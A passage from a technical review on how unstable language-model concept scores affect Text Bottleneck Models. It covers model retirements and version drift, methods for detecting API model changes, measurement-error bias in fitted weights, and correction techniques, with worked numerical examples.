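Ludan and colleagues built the original Text Bottleneck Model on the GPT-4 snapshot gpt-4-0613. On April 22, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut the snapshot down on October 23 and named GPT-5.6 Sol as the substitute (OpenAI's *Deprecations*). By November, OpenAI no longer listed the snapshot among upcoming shutdowns, so it is almost certainly gone from the standard service. Some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. The GPT-3.5 snapshot that Ludan and colleagues trained as a comparison was due to shut down on September 28.

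Researchers replicating a study can still use the published code, datasets and prompts. They can give the same concept questions to a newer model and compare its answers with human answers. If someone saved the original scores, researchers can also refit the prediction layer and check the reported weights and accuracy.

Without access to the snapshot, nobody can score a new review exactly as the original system would have, or measure how much that system's scores varied between runs. Repeating the search for concepts is even harder, because a different model may propose different concepts, and its scores may change which ones the system keeps. To measure how much the scoring alone has changed, researchers should keep the old concepts and only rescore the texts.

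Other studies will soon have the same problem. GPT-4o mini, which Chuang and colleagues, Oda and colleagues, and Liu all used, is due to shut down on January 14, 2027, along with the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots. OpenAI gave three months' notice, on October 14, 2026. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline.

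### The same essays, scored by successive versions

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models score 977 Portuguese student essays from 0 to 1000, three times each. The models included five pairs, each with an older and a newer version from the same company.

| Version change | Change in average score | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
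| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. The correlation with human scores stayed the same or rose slightly each time, so checking only the correlation would not have revealed that Sonnet 4.6 marked the same essays 133 points lower. That change showed up in a measure that also counts the distance between scores, which fell from 0.36 to 0.25.

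Suppose a new version lowers every menu-variety score by the same share of its scale, which is about 0.27 points on a scale from −1 to +1. With the weight of 0.7 from the invented restaurant example, the predicted ratings would fall by 0.19 stars, although the restaurants are as good as before.

A constant shift in scores is easy to correct. When Sunkavalli adjusted each Sonnet version using 100 essays with human scores, the apparent decline of 133 points disappeared on average, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. But the versions' scores for individual essays also differed from the human scores. Across the models, correcting for the average difference between model and human scores reduced the typical error only from 191 to 160 points.

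A new version can also change which texts score highest. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) measured this with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of texts that two sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across successive versions of three open model families, τ was 0.61, 0.51 and 0.18. Without ties, a τ of 0.61 means that about 80% of pairs kept their order, and 0.18 means that about 59% did, compared with 50% expected by chance.

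Some of that would have happened anyway, because most of the models reached a τ of only 0.68 to 0.82 when the same version scored the texts twice. A version change altered the membership of the top 30% more than repeating the same version did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. As with rewording, shifting the scores can't undo a change in their order.

### One snapshot, a year apart

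In these comparisons, the researchers knew that the model had changed. Facchini instead tested a snapshot that should have stayed the same, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. In September 2025 and again in September 2026, the model read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Each round had 5,400 calls, which used the same pitch but varied the founder's name and university. The prompt files for the two rounds were byte-for-byte identical.

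The model invested more in founders from elite universities both times, but the premium was about a fifth smaller a year later, and the overall pattern of effects differed significantly.

These results are a strong reason not to treat a dated model name as a guarantee of consistent results. They are weaker evidence about the cause, because Facchini's software did not save the model name that OpenAI returned in 2025, and the results don't show whether the weights, settings or equipment changed. We also can't infer from a small shift in investment amounts how far a score for menu variety would have moved.

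### What providers have admitted

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that made Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025. The first began on August 5 and sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Some users were affected more than others because later requests from the same user tended to go to the same wrong server. Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), marks this fault as resolved on September 17.

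Another fault affected the choice of the next token. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes this method could drop the most probable one. In the earlier example, a review had a 70% chance of "low variety", 25% of "uncertain" and 5% of "wide variety". If the software drops "low variety", the other two answers share all the probability, and the review gets "uncertain" 83% of the time. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models. In December 2024, the company had found a related fault that occasionally dropped the most probable token at a temperature of zero.

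Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake later in its reply. It can't do that in a one-word concept answer, so these faults could harm concept scores more than ordinary conversations.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes changes to the company's coding tool. In March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort and told users at the time. A caching fault then made the tool discard its earlier reasoning on every turn. In April, Anthropic added a hidden instruction that limited final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance. Direct calls to the models were not affected, so a bottleneck that used them would not have been either. The case still shows that a default setting or a line of hidden text can affect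 performance while the weights stay the same.

### Detecting a change from one token

Users can test the model themselves without waiting for an incident report. An early example, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), found large differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that those versions were publicly identified as different, and that benchmark tests of this kind take thousands of queries. A later project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

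Their own method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. It repeats the request, for example ten times now and ten times next month. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the software gives it the lowest log probability on that list. It then averages each token's log probability over each set of ten replies and calculates

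S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens, āᵢ is the average for token i in the first set, and b̄ᵢ is its average in the second. If one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.62 and another's from −2.00 to −1.90, and there are no others, S is (0.12 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.11.

S is almost never exactly zero, because batching and hardware differences make the probabilities vary even in an unchanged model. To find out whether 0.11 is unusual, the software pools all 20 replies, then repeatedly splits them at random into two sets of ten and recalculates S. If only 3 of 1,000 splits give an S of 0.11 or more, an unchanged model would produce a difference this large about 0.3% of the time.

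Averaging repeated readings of a log probability can reveal a small permanent shift that the noise would otherwise hide. If a single reading typically varies by 0.05, the average of ten independent readings varies by only about 0.016. The prompt doesn't need to relate to the change, because training usually alters all the weights and so affects the reply even to a meaningless letter.

To measure the method's sensitivity, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open models by training them further, adding noise to their weights or removing some of their weights. They report the AUC, which is the probability that S is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test based on 100 algebra questions. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning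 on one conversation, but LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights far less, was much harder to detect. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for the algebra test.

They also checked 189 live services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models that other companies host. They found none in 19 OpenAI services. Two of the hosting companies said they couldn't share details, and one of them added that it makes changes regularly.

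The live test was much less sensitive than the laboratory one. To avoid false alarms, it counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0, which means that token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The result for OpenAI therefore doesn't rule out the kind of change that Facchini found. Such a change could also have happened after the monitoring ended.

### Detecting a change without probabilities

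Only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter returned token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents B3IT, a method for detecting model changes that needs only the written output. B3IT looks for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost tied as the most probable reply.

The software sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. It sends each border input another 50 times to record how often each answer appears. To check later whether the model has changed, it sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with the record. If a prompt that used to give two answers now always gives the same one, the model has probably changed.

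A low temperature magnifies small changes. When two tokens' raw scores differ by Δ, the probability of the leading token at temperature T is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

If two tokens are exactly tied, each has a 50% probability at any temperature. If a change in the model opens a gap of 0.05 between their logits, the leading token's probability rises to 99.3% at T = 0.01, but only to 51.2% at T = 1. This test depends on near-ties, which also make borderline concept answers unreliable.

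| | Log probability tracking | B3IT |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Token probabilities | Written output, at a temperature of zero or close to it |
| Average AUC | 0.915 | 0.90 |
| Cost of hourly checks for a year | $0.14 | $2.20 |
| Changes found in live services | 37 in 189 services, over four months | 8 in 53 services, over 23 days |

*The AUC values come from different sets of models and alterations. Costs are at GPT-4.1 prices.*

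B3IT did slightly worse than log probability tracking on the same model changes. Its AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. The next best method that uses only text output had an overall AUC of 0.61 at the same cost.

One of the eight live changes has a public explanation. On January 29, 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to one with 14 billion parameters, and recorded the switch in its changelog.

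B3IT found border inputs for 73–78% of the services it searched. It works poorly if a model reasons before answering and the service hides the reasoning, because the user can't see the first token. It also needs a low temperature, which several current commercial models don't allow. At a fixed temperature of 1, detecting a shift from 50% to 51.2% would take thousands of replies. If the service also hides the model's probabilities, neither method is practical.

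### A change in the model or a change in the score?

An alarm from either test means the model's output has changed somewhere, but the scores for menu variety may not have changed. One step of fine-tuning can measurably alter the reply to "x" and still leave the answers for nearly all reviews unchanged.

Scores can also change without setting off an alarm. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a set of 24 test requests had only an 18% chance of including an affected one, and one odd reply would barely have moved the average. General signs of change in a model also don't reliably identify which texts to recheck. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested several such signs on programming problems. One of them, the change in the probability the model assigned to an answer, predicted failures fairly well after one Qwen update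 but was little better than guessing after the next.

The direct test for a model change is to rescore a fixed set of reference texts with the same prompt. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes such a set, with human labels that also stay fixed. Suppose the average menu score of incoming reviews falls in November. Restaurants may have cut their menus, or the model may now score the same text lower. If the scores of the reference texts have fallen too, the model has changed, because the texts and the prompt are the same as before.

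For menu variety, the set should include reviews that praise the menu, complain about it, do both or never mention it. Most should be a random sample of the reviews that the bottleneck normally scores, so that the average change is realistic. A few extra borderline reviews can give an earlier warning, but their scores should be averaged separately because they would exaggerate the change. Scoring the whole set several times at the start shows how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.

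The number of texts depends on the smallest shift that matters. If δ is that shift and s is the standard deviation of the change from text to text, a paired test at the usual 5% level has about an 80% chance of detecting it with

m ≈ 7.85 · (s / δ)²

texts. For a shift of 0.2 on the scale from −1 to +1, with s = 0.5, that is 49 reviews. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the shift of 19 points required about 100.

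A bottleneck with 30 concepts needs a separate check for each. Testing each at the 5% level would produce 1.5 false alarms on average even if nothing had changed, so each check should use a stricter threshold of about 0.17%. With 50 reviews, one full check takes 1,500 calls, far more than the test that sends an "x". It therefore makes sense to run the "x" test often, where the service allows it, and to rescore the reference texts after an alarm, after an announced change and at regular intervals.

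Changes in individual scores can cancel out in the average, so the comparison should also cover how the texts rank and the share of answers that changed. Comparing the new scores with human labels shows whether they are better or worse. Sonnet 4.5 moved closer to the human essay scores than Sonnet 4 had been, while Sonnet 4.6 moved further away. In an example record from Camuffo and colleagues, agreement with human labels falls from 0.61 to 0.58 after a model update, which passes their check, and to 0.53 after a change in precision, which triggers a warning.

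Before a provider retires a model, the old and new models are usually both available for a few months. That is the best time to score the reference texts with both, because after the shutdown only saved scores from the old model will remain.

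## How do unstable scores change a bottleneck's explanation?

The bottleneck's explanation is the set of weights in its prediction layer, which depend on the scores used to train that layer. Random errors in the scores make a concept look less important than it is, and can make a concept with no effect look important. The theory behind this comes from statistical work on regressions with badly measured inputs. The empirical evidence comes mostly from social science, where researchers use language-model labels in regressions, and from five training runs of the Text Bottleneck Model. We found no study that varies the scoring prompts inside a complete text bottleneck and compares the resulting weights.

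### Random errors shrink a weight

Suppose a restaurant's star rating depends on the true menu-variety score x with a weight of w, and also on influences unrelated to the menu. The language model doesn't give us x. It gives us s = x + e, where e is a random error unrelated to the true score and to everything else that affects the rating. A linear regression on a single score sets the weight to the covariance of the score and the rating, divided by the variance of the score. The error leaves the covariance unchanged but adds to the variance:

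fitted weight = Cov(s, stars) / Var(s) = w · Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(e))

If the true scores have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 0.5, the true weight is multiplied by 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, so a weight of 0.9 becomes 0.6. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (Canen and Enamorado, 2026) gives this formula as the classical case. More training texts narrow the uncertainty around 0.6 but don't move the estimate back toward 0.9.

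The same fraction is the correlation between two sets of scores with independent errors of equal size. If two runs on the same reviews have a correlation of 0.67, random differences between runs shrink the weight by about a third. The correlation doesn't measure errors that both runs share.

A weight of 0.6 is right for predicting star ratings. Raising it back to 0.9 would increase the menu score's contribution to the squared error from 0.27 to 0.41, because the layer would rely too heavily on a noisy score. The weight therefore correctly describes how the classifier uses the score, but understates how much menu variety matters to customers.

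Shrinkage can also change which concept looks most important, because a concept's estimated weight depends partly on how reliably the language model scores it. If atmosphere has a true weight of 0.7, is unrelated to the menu and is scored without error, its estimated weight stays at 0.7 and is now higher than menu variety's, which has shrunk to 0.6.

### Weight moves to related concepts

Concepts in a bottleneck usually go together, since a restaurant with good food often has a good menu too. Suppose that food quality affects the rating with a weight of 1 and menu variety has no effect at all. Both true scores have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The language model scores the menu perfectly but scores the food with an error variance of 0.5. The regression then has to satisfy two equations:

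1.5 · w(food) + 0.6 · w(menu) = 1

0.6 · w(food) + 1.0 · w(menu) = 0.6

The numbers on the left are the variances and the covariance of the scores, and those on the right are each score's covariance with the rating. The solution gives food a weight of 0.56 and the menu a weight of 0.26. The menu gets a weight because its score contains information about the food that is missing from the noisy food score. A reader would wrongly conclude that customers care about menu variety.

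| Correlation between the concepts | Weight on food (true value 1) | Weight on menu (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

*Fitted weights when only the food score contains errors, with a variance of 0.5.*

At a correlation of 0.9, the concept with no effect has more than twice the weight of the one that matters. A weight's sign can also change. At a correlation of 0.6, the menu's weight is always 0.26 too high, so if large menus lowered ratings, with a true weight of −0.2, the explanation would show +0.06.

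High correlations between concepts are likely in practice. Ludan and colleagues reviewed the concepts that GPT-4 had generated for six datasets and judged about 25% of them redundant given the others. When two concepts are nearly the same, the one that the language model scores more consistently will tend to get most of the weight.

### Shifts and stretches of the scale

Some changes in scores do no harm if we refit the layer. Suppose a new prompt turns every score s for a concept into a + b · s. Refitting an unpenalized linear layer then divides the concept's weight w by b and lowers the baseline by w · a / b, so every prediction stays the same. If menu scores from −1 to +1 become scores from 1 to 5, then a is 3 and b is 2. A weight of 0.7 becomes 0.35, and a baseline of 2.8 stars becomes 1.75.

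The halved weight can still mislead readers. Ludan and colleagues measure a concept's importance by the absolute value of its weight, so doubling the length of its scale halves its apparent importance. Multiplying each concept's weight by the standard deviation of that concept's scores removes this effect.

A frozen layer keeps its old weights when the scores change. A uniform drop in the scores, as in the earlier example of a new model version, therefore lowers the predicted ratings. The global explanation doesn't show the change because the weights are the same, and the explanation of each prediction wrongly attributes the lower rating to the restaurant. More accurate scores can also cause errors. A frozen weight of 0.6 that was right for noisy scores is too small for accurate ones, so it pulls the predictions too close to the average.

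A penalized layer adjusts only partly. Ridge regression, which QA-Emb uses, adds a cost of λw² to the average squared error. For one concept, the fitted weight is

w = Cov(s, stars) / (Var(s) + λ)

Suppose Var(s) is 1, the covariance is 0.7 and λ is 0.1. The weight is then 0.7 / 1.1 = 0.64. If a new prompt halves every score, the variance falls to 0.25 and the covariance to 0.35, so the weight rises to 0.35 / 0.35 = 1.0. Keeping the same predictions would require a weight of 1.27, double the original. The penalty has therefore reduced the concept's influence by about a fifth, simply because the scores cover a shorter range. Adding the same amount to every score has no such effect, because the baseline can adjust for the shift and is normally not penalized.

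Ludan and colleagues fitted their layers with the scikit-learn library. Its logistic regression includes this kind of penalty by default, but its ordinary linear regression has none. With those defaults, the length of a concept's scale would affect the explanations of their classifiers but not their star-rating predictions.

In practice, score changes usually combine a shift or stretch that applies to every text with changes that differ from text to text, as with the essay scores from successive model versions. Refitting removes the shift or stretch, and the rest acts as error.

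### Errors that go with the outcome

The shrinkage formula assumes that errors are unrelated to the true score and to everything else that affects the outcome. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, an econometric framework first released in 2024, give a more general result. For a single concept used as a predictor,

fitted weight = A · true weight + B

A is the slope from regressing the true scores on the model's scores. B is the slope from regressing the residual on the model's scores, where the residual is the part of the outcome that the true score doesn't explain. With purely random errors, A is the shrinkage factor and B is zero.

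For yes/no scores, A is the share of "yes" answers that should be yes, minus the share of "no" answers that should be yes. If half the reviews describe a varied menu and the model mislabels 10% of those and 10% of the rest, A is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

B matters when the errors are correlated with the outcome, as in the leakage described earlier, where a happy customer's tone raises the menu score. With a true weight of 0.3, an A of 0.8 and a B of 0.2, the fitted weight is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44, so the menu looks more important than it is. In simulations by Canen and Enamorado, ordinary regression often gave about half the true weight, but sometimes gave considerably more than the true weight.

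Overall accuracy does not show A or B. Ludwig and colleagues point out that even small model errors can bias a regression if they are correlated with the other variables in it.

### Do the weights change in practice?

Ludwig and colleagues tested this on 2019 news headlines about publicly traded companies. Five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 mini, labelled each headline as positive, negative or neutral for the company. The researchers gave each model nine prompts, which varied the answer format, assigned a persona such as a finance expert, or told the model to think carefully. For each of the 45 combinations of model and prompt, they regressed the company's later stock return on the labels, so the labels were predictors, as they are in a bottleneck.

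| Label | Return after 1 day | After 5 days | After 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −2.48 to 0.08 | −1.79 to 0.47 | −1.58 to 1.19 |
| Negative | 0.09 to 3.47 | −0.20 to 2.33 | −0.13 to 2.51 |

*Range of the middle 90% of coefficients across models and prompts.*

The coefficients on positive news ranged from clearly negative to positive, although the headlines and returns were the same. This range probably overstates the problem for a bottleneck. The regressions also included the model's judgment of the size of the news and the interaction between size and label, so each coefficient in the table describes news of zero size. Such a coefficient is hard to interpret and may be especially unstable. Stock returns are also very hard to predict, so a few changed labels can change the coefficients a lot.

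A second test, on 10,000 bills from the US Congress, gave more stable results. The models labelled each bill's policy area, and the regressions related that label to the sponsor's party and ideology and to the chamber where the bill began. The middle 90% of coefficients clearly included both positive and negative values for only one of 15 combinations of policy area and predictor. The coefficients still varied in size, for example from 0.001 to 0.012 for the link between health bills and the Senate.

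*What Makes a Good Response?* (Ivey, Field and Xiao, 2026) contains the test most like a bottleneck. It examines which qualities of an answer in a research interview make it useful to the study, using a regression with ten predictors for 16,940 answers. GPT-5.4 scored seven of the predictors from 1 to 3, including clarity, specificity and relevance to the research question. The other three, such as length, came directly from the text. GPT-5.4 also scored the outcome, how far the answer contributed to the study's published results.

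Ivey and colleagues then rescored the whole dataset once with Gemini 3.1 Pro and twice more with GPT-5.4, using reworded prompts for the GPT-5.4 runs. Relevance to the research question had by far the largest weight in the original run and all three rescorings. In the original run, its standardized weight was 0.54, compared with 0.14 for the next predictor. The smaller weights varied between runs. Clarity and average surprisal, a measure of how unpredictable an answer's words are, each had no statistically significant effect in three of the four runs. Software calculates surprisal without a prompt, so its values didn't change between runs. Its weight changed because the scores for the other predictors or the outcome changed.

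They also tested for shrinkage with a method called SIMEX, which adds more noise to the scores, measures how the weights change, and extrapolates back to scores with no noise. In the first example, raising the error variance from 0.5 to 1.0 and then 1.5 lowers the weight from 0.60 to 0.45 and then 0.36. Extrapolating that curve to an error variance of zero gives the true weight of 0.9. In the interview study, relevance still ranked first after this correction, but three of the seven significant predictors lost significance: relevance to the interviewer's question, spontaneity, and how well an answer stands on its own. That is what we would expect if some of their original weight came from correlated predictors with noisier scores, although SIMEX also makes the estimates less certain.

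This is encouraging for large weights and much less so for small ones. But the study had more than 60 times the 250 texts usually used to train a Text Bottleneck Model, and only ten predictors, which were fairly weakly correlated. The same model scored relevance and the outcome, so shared errors may have inflated the largest weight. In a bottleneck with 30 overlapping concepts and a few hundred texts, we should expect more weights to change.

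### A reversed sign

Changing the labels can also reverse a conclusion. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, ran the same regressions with human labels and with language-model labels. One dataset contained tweets by members of the US Congress, labelled as civil or uncivil. With human labels, Republicans' tweets were less uncivil than Democrats', after controlling for chamber and gender. With labels from five current models, each prompted with and without examples, all ten regressions showed Republicans' tweets as more uncivil, and eight of these results were statistically significant.

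The labels were the outcome in these regressions, not the predictors, and errors in an outcome have different effects. Random noise in a numerical outcome makes the weights less certain but doesn't bias them. With yes/no labels, errors equally common for both parties shrink the gap between them, but can't reverse it unless the labels are worse than guessing. The reversal therefore means the models' error rates differed between the parties. If the true gap were −3 percentage points and the models wrongly called an extra 10% of Republican tweets uncivil, the measured gap would be +7.

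This result shows that ten sets of labels can all lead to the same wrong answer, but not how often the weights in a bottleneck change sign. Any two of the five best set-ups shared 52% of their errors on average, compared with about 13% if the errors had been independent. Repeating the analysis with another language model would have confirmed the mistake. But RoBERTa, a much smaller model that Timoneda and Vallejo Vera had trained on human labels, gave almost the same result as the human labels.

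The other two datasets showed no such reversal. For newspaper articles about foreign threats, the best model's labels gave nearly the same trend over time as the human labels, while other models overstated or understated it. For negative campaign advertisements, the best models matched the human result and others overstated it.

### Correcting the weights with human labels

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera corrected these regressions with design-based supervised learning, a method by Egami and colleagues. People label a random sample of the texts, and π is the probability that a text is in the sample. Texts outside the sample keep the model's label. Those inside it get

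corrected label = model label + (human label − model label) / π

Suppose π is 10%, and the model labels a civil tweet as uncivil, so its label is 1 instead of 0. If the tweet is in the sample, its corrected label is 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9. Otherwise, its label stays at 1. The average over possible samples is 0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × 1 = 0, which is the human label. Individual corrected labels can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1, but a regression on them gives the right weights on average. The sample has to be random, because the correction fails if people label only the easy texts or the most recent ones.

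The correction brought every regression on the tweets to within about 0.02 of the human result, even for a model that had mislabelled 48% of them. But it also made the estimates less precise. With 10% of the tweets labelled by hand, the 95% confidence interval was 0.30 wide for the best model and 0.46 for the worst. Using only the hand-labelled tweets gave a narrower interval of 0.25. Combining the labels of three open models did only about as well as using the hand-labelled tweets alone.

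Ludwig and colleagues had more success with a similar correction, which measures how the model's errors depend on the predictors in a human-labelled sample and subtracts the result. They drew 5,000 congressional bills, 250 of them with human labels, and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of model, prompt and regression. Without correction, a typical 95% confidence interval contained the right answer only 78% to 92% of the time, depending on the model. With correction, it did so about 93% of the time for all four models. The corrected estimates were also always more precise than those from the 250 human labels alone. The two studies are consistent, because by Ludwig and colleagues' formulas, model labels add precision only if they are accurate enough, and many of the tweet labels were not accurate enough.

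A bottleneck uses the labels as predictors, so we have to correct different quantities. A linear layer's weights depend only on the variances and covariances of the scores and on their covariances with the outcome. We can calculate each of these from the model's scores for all texts, then add the human value minus the model value, both calculated from the hand-labelled sample. In the first example, the variance is 1.5 for the model's menu scores and 1 for the human scores, so the correction is −0.5. Both sets of scores have a covariance of 0.9 with the ratings. The corrected weight is 0.9 / (1.5 − 0.5) = 0.9, the true value.

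This takes a lot of work when there are many concepts. Thirty concepts have 465 variances and covariances, and labelling 250 reviews for all of them takes 7,500 human judgments. The corrected weights are also wrong for making predictions from noisy scores, so anyone who needs both explanations and predictions would have to keep two sets of weights.

Canen and Enamorado offer a correction that needs no human labels. It uses one measurement as an instrument for another, which means replacing the variance of the scores in the formula with the covariance of two separate measurements:

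corrected weight = Cov(s₂, stars) / Cov(s₁, s₂)

If the two sets of errors are independent, they drop out of both covariances, and the example gives 0.9 / 1 = 0.9. Canen and Enamorado obtain their measurements from separate random parts of a dataset. When they reanalysed a study of speeches in the German parliament, the estimated effects of gendered language on other members' reactions grew by 50% to 100% for most outcomes.

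For a bottleneck, the two measurements could come from repeated runs or reworded prompts, but they would then share much of their error. Ludwig and colleagues reject using one prompt as an instrument for another for this reason, and the shared errors on the tweets support them. Canen and Enamorado acknowledge that their method needs the measurements' errors to be independent. They also argue that some concepts, such as the political slant of an article, have no fully trustworthy human labels. Their method is a reasonable way to remove random variation between runs, but it can't remove the error from a cheerful tone that raises the menu score every time.

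### Five training runs of one bottleneck

Unstable scores can also change which concepts enter the explanation, because the Text Bottleneck Model keeps only those that improve its predictions enough. In the first example, the true menu scores would explain 81% of the variance in ratings, but the noisy ones explain only 54%. The model may therefore reject a useful concept with noisy scores and keep a vaguer one that is easier to score instead.

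Ludan and colleagues trained the model five times on restaurant reviews, with the usual 250 training texts. Most runs found menu variety, food quality, service, ambiance and the reviewer's expectations, and these concepts had large weights. The mean squared errors were 0.43, 0.48, 0.29, 0.36 and 0.48, so the highest was about two thirds larger than the lowest.

The two most accurate runs had the least useful explanations. Both included concepts that nearly restate the star rating, such as "Dining Experience" and "Overall Restaurant Quality". Someone who trained five models and kept the most accurate would have chosen one of these two runs.

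We can't tell from the five runs how much of the variation came from the scores. GPT-4 proposed the concepts and scored the reviews anew in each run, and each early choice affected which reviews the system used to look for the next concept. To isolate the effect of the scores, we would have to keep the concepts fixed, rescore the reviews several times, and refit the layer each time.

Training on too few texts makes the weights unstable even if the scores are perfect. Ludan and colleagues also trained three models on 50 reviews each. Performance improved until the models had about five concepts, then declined, partly because the system added very specific concepts, such as "Menu Misrepresentation", and partly because 50 reviews contain too little information to estimate the weights reliably.

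Other bottleneck studies have repeated only the search for concepts. *Concepts in Motion* (2025), on video classification, used GPT-5 to create five sets of concepts and found only moderate differences in accuracy. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* repeated its search five times for an image dataset and found that the sets overlapped moderately in meaning but differed noticeably in wording and level of detail. When different concepts give similar accuracy, several explanations can fit the same data about equally well.

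### The uncertainty that BC-LLM measures

One response to unstable scores is to report many possible explanations instead of one. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) do this with a system called BC-LLM. It produces a posterior distribution, which assigns a probability to each set of concepts and its weights, given the training data.

The system starts with a small set of concepts, usually four to ten, and replaces them one at a time. It removes a concept, shows a language model a summary of a random part of the data (half, for instance), and asks for a replacement. The model scores the texts on the new concept, and the system compares how well the old and new sets predict the outcomes in the rest of the data. In the simplest version, it always accepts the new concept if those outcomes are at least as probable under the new set. If they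 are 0.3 times as probable, it accepts the concept 30% of the time. After several rounds, the share of accepted sets that contain a concept shows how strongly the data support it.

Feng and colleagues used BC-LLM to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital, based on doctors' notes. A history of drug use appeared in 76% of the sampled models and the closely related "substance dependence" in 6%. A single bottleneck would have shown one without indicating that the other was a candidate. In a simulation where smoking affected the outcome, BC-LLM spread its probability over several almost identical questions about smoking, which correctly reflects the uncertainty when the data can't separate them.

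BC-LLM's posterior doesn't account for errors in the scores, because the calculation treats them as exact. Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough data, BC-LLM converges on the best set of concepts even if the language model proposes bad ones, but "best" here means best at predicting the outcome from the scores the model gave. The language model can give a probability such as 0.5 to express uncertainty, but the prediction layer treats that as an exact value too.

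In the first example, a large dataset would therefore produce a narrow posterior around 0.6, with almost no probability on the true weight of 0.9. If a better prompt cut the error variance from 0.5 to 0.125, the posterior would move to about 0.8 and be just as narrow. Neither posterior's width would reflect how much the estimate depends on the scoring. To see this uncertainty, we would have to run BC-LLM on several scorings and compare the results.

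*Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* estimates how uncertain each label from the language model is and uses this estimate when training the bottleneck. A full account of a bottleneck's explanation would need both this uncertainty about labels and BC-LLM's uncertainty about which concepts belong in the model.

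## Which practices make concept scores more reproducible?

It helps to identify the largest source of variation first, because each remedy works on only some sources. For example, repeating a call doesn't reduce variation caused by prompt wording, and a badly chosen scale remains a problem even if the model is frozen. Most of the evidence comes from text annotation and from models that judge other models' output. One practice, keeping only concepts that independent models score similarly, has evidence from complete classifiers built on named features.

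### A small crossed experiment

In a crossed design, every text gets a score under every combination of conditions. For menu variety, the design could look like this:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Review | 60 reviews, drawn at random |
| Wording | 4 paraphrases that people have checked for meaning |
| Scale | 1 to 5 and 0 to 10, both normalized |
| Model | 2 models from different companies |
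| Run | 3 identical calls |

This takes 60 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 2,880 calls for one concept. Testing five concepts takes 14,400 calls, slightly fewer than scoring 500 reviews once on 30 concepts.

The analysis has to separate uniform shifts in the scores, which refitting the prediction layer absorbs, from changes that differ between reviews. A random-effects model, which standard statistical software can fit, estimates the variance due to each effect. Suppose it gives these results for the part that refitting can't correct:

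| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Real differences between reviews | 1.00 |
| Wording | 0.20 |
| Scale | 0.10 |
| Model | 0.30 |
| Run | 0.15 |

*Invented figures.*

Averaging over several levels of a condition divides its variance by the number of levels. If we ignore effects that arise only from particular combinations of conditions, then

reliability = V(reviews) / (V(reviews) + V(wording)/n_w + V(scale)/n_s + V(model)/n_m + V(run)/n)

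where n_w, n_s and n_m are the numbers of wordings, scales and models, and n is the total number of calls per review. A single call has a reliability of 1 / 1.75 = 0.57. Four calls improve it by an amount that depends on how we use them:

| Four calls per review | Reliability |
|---|---|
| One prompt, run four times | 0.61 |
| Four wordings, one run each | 0.67 |
| Two wordings on each of two models | 0.72 |

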